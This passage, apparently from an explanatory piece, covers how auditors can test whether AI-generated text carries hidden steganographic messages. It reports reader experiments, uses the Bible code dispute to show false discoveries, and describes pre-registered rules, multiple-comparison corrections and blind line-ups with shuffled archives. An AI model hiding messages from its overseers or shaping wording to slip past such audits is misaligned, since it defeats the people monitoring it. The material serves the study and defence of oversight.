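| Task | Chance | Individual readers | Most common answer among five |
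|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the secret word, pick the real hint from six | 16.7% | 77.3% | 88.9% |
| Not knowing the secret word, guess it from the hint | 8.3% | 44.6% | 68.4% |

The two tasks differ, so subtracting one row from the other does not give a steganographic gap. The hints also work through their meaning, whereas a code in the order of six causes would give readers no meaning to guess from. The second row is still useful to an assessor, because people without inside knowledge guessed the secret far more often than chance, and pooling five guesses helped considerably. A panel of readers who write down their guesses separately should therefore catch more veiled remarks than a single auditor.

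Models were also worse than people at keeping their hints from outsiders. When language models were the readers, hints from Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88 out of 100 for usefulness to an informed reader and 69 for leakage to an uninformed one. Hints written by people scored 91 for usefulness and 34 for leakage.

### Testing someone who has the key

An outsider with a key is unlikely to volunteer for a test. But if the checks on the other readers reveal a pattern in the wording, the assessor can give it to volunteers as a key and test whether they can decode messages with it. Comparable volunteers without the key serve as sentinels.

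People can't forget a text or a key between trials. Nobody should therefore see the same hypothesis twice, and anyone who has had the key can no longer act as a sentinel. Answers from one person also tend to resemble each other, so 20 volunteers who answer 20 questions each provide less information than 400 volunteers who answer one each.

A reader can give the right answer without decoding anything. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) makes this point about language models and separates two checks that are just as useful with people: whether the text states the message openly, and whether the reader's answer changes when researchers change the encoded information. For the second check, the assessor can swap northern and southern forms, as with the inference network. If volunteers who have the key give the same answers after the swap, they are not using it.

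### The Bible code dispute

An auditor who tries to catch every veiled remark will also flag remarks that hide nothing. Motwani and colleagues warn that an overseer who flagged messages like GPT-4's vague hint would raise many more false alarms. The best-documented case of people apparently finding messages that were not there involves the Book of Genesis.

In *Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis*, Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg (1994) searched the Hebrew text for words spelled by equally spaced letters, such as every tenth letter. They looked for the names of 32 famous rabbis, who lived long after Genesis was written, and for their birth or death dates. They reported that each rabbi's names tended to appear unusually close to his own dates.

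Their test looked careful. They compared the true pairing of rabbis and dates with 999,999 random pairings, and on the best of four measures only three random pairings did better. That put the true pairing fourth in a million. They multiplied this by four, because they had tried four measures:

4 × 0.000004 = 0.000016, or about 1 in 60,000

They also ran the test on six control texts, including part of a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace* and a copy of Genesis with its letters shuffled. None gave a significant result.

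In *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* (1999), McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues found the weakness in the list of names. A famous rabbi may have a full name, nicknames and acronyms, with several spellings of each. The original list contained fewer than half of the available names, and no strict rule determined which ones it included. Two of the critics made a rival list that kept 83 of the names, dropped 20 and added 29. A scholar who examined both lists found no essential difference in quality.

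| List of names | Genesis | *War and Peace* |
|---|---|---|
| Original | About 1 in 60,000 | Not significant |
| Rival | Not significant | 1 in a million |

The critics had chosen the rival names to fit *War and Peace*, a novel nobody believes contains prophecies about rabbis. Their list shows that freedom to choose the names was enough to produce a spectacular result.

Other choices had also favoured Genesis. McKay and colleagues considered eight ways of writing a date, which can be combined in 255 ways. The original study's combination ranked first on two of four measures of success, third on another and sixth on the last. The finding also depended on very little data. Removing the four rabbis who contributed most weakened the result from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30.

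McKay and colleagues didn't claim to know how the choices came to fit so well. They pointed out that adjusting one choice can make others look adjusted too, so the fit didn't require anyone to try every variation. Their strongest evidence came from new data. A historian who had not seen the original list drew up his own names for the same 32 rabbis. With his names, about 23% of random pairings did at least as well as the true one, even on the most favourable measure. For a new set of 26 rabbis, the figure was 40%.

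### Fixing the rule before looking

An auditor has the same freedom with the crop hypothesis. They might try ten ways of reading one of its word choices as yes or no, ten facts to compare the answers with, such as the region or the seed supplier, and ten ways of selecting hypotheses from the archive. That makes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 candidate rules.

Suppose the auditor counts a rule as a match if it gives the right answer for ten hypotheses in a row. For a rule that carries no information, the chance is 1 in 1,024, or roughly 1 in 1,000. If the rules are independent, the chance that at least one of them matches is

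1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 63%

An auditor who reported only the successful rule could call its match a one-in-a-thousand coincidence, even though at least one of the rules tried was more likely than not to match by chance. To keep the chance of any false match to about 5%, each rule's own chance of a false match would have to be no more than 1 in 20,000.

That correction works only if the auditor knows how many rules were available, including those that would have been tried if the earlier ones had failed. Witztum and colleagues corrected for their four measures but not for the choice of names. As with codes sampled from a model, it is safer to test the rule on hypotheses that weren't used to find it. The auditor should first write the rule down in full, including which terms count as equivalent, which hypotheses to include and what counts as a match. A rule that matched by luck has about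 a 1-in-1,000 chance of also getting ten new hypotheses right.

Control texts are a useful second precaution, but the Bible code shows how they can fail. A list of names that fits Genesis by luck or selection is unlikely to fit *War and Peace* as well, so a null result there proves little. Readers need the same chance to come up with a rule from the control texts as from the real text.

A blind line-up is one way to do this. A program makes 19 copies of the archive and, in each, randomly swaps the wording and order among hypotheses that name the same causes. This keeps the meaning and the generator's general habits but breaks any link between a hypothesis's form and its district. The auditor receives all 20 archives without knowing which is genuine and may try any number of rules, as long as each rule is tried on every archive. If there is no code, the genuine archive has a 1 in 20 chance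 of producing the most striking match, or 1 in 100 if there are 99 altered copies.

### Persuasion needs no decoding

A hypothesis can also influence people without containing a hidden message. If it lists drought first among several causes, an official may take drought for the main cause and spend the budget on irrigation. The official needs no key to be influenced this way, and an auditor can see the same list. Confident phrasing or a one-sided choice of evidence can have a similar effect.

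Persuasion changes what people think about the text's open subject, while a hidden message gives some readers information that the plain meaning doesn't contain. To tell them apart, the assessor might ask readers of the original and of a shuffled copy how likely it is that drought was the main cause, and then ask them to name the region. If the order of the causes changes everyone's view of drought but doesn't help anyone name the region, the text is persuasive and the test has found no code.

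Misleading emphasis can still do harm, but searching the wording for a code would not correct it. Suppose readers of the original put the chance that drought was the main cause at 60%, while the evidence supports only 35%. The developers could help these readers by listing the causes in random order and printing a well-tested probability beside each one.
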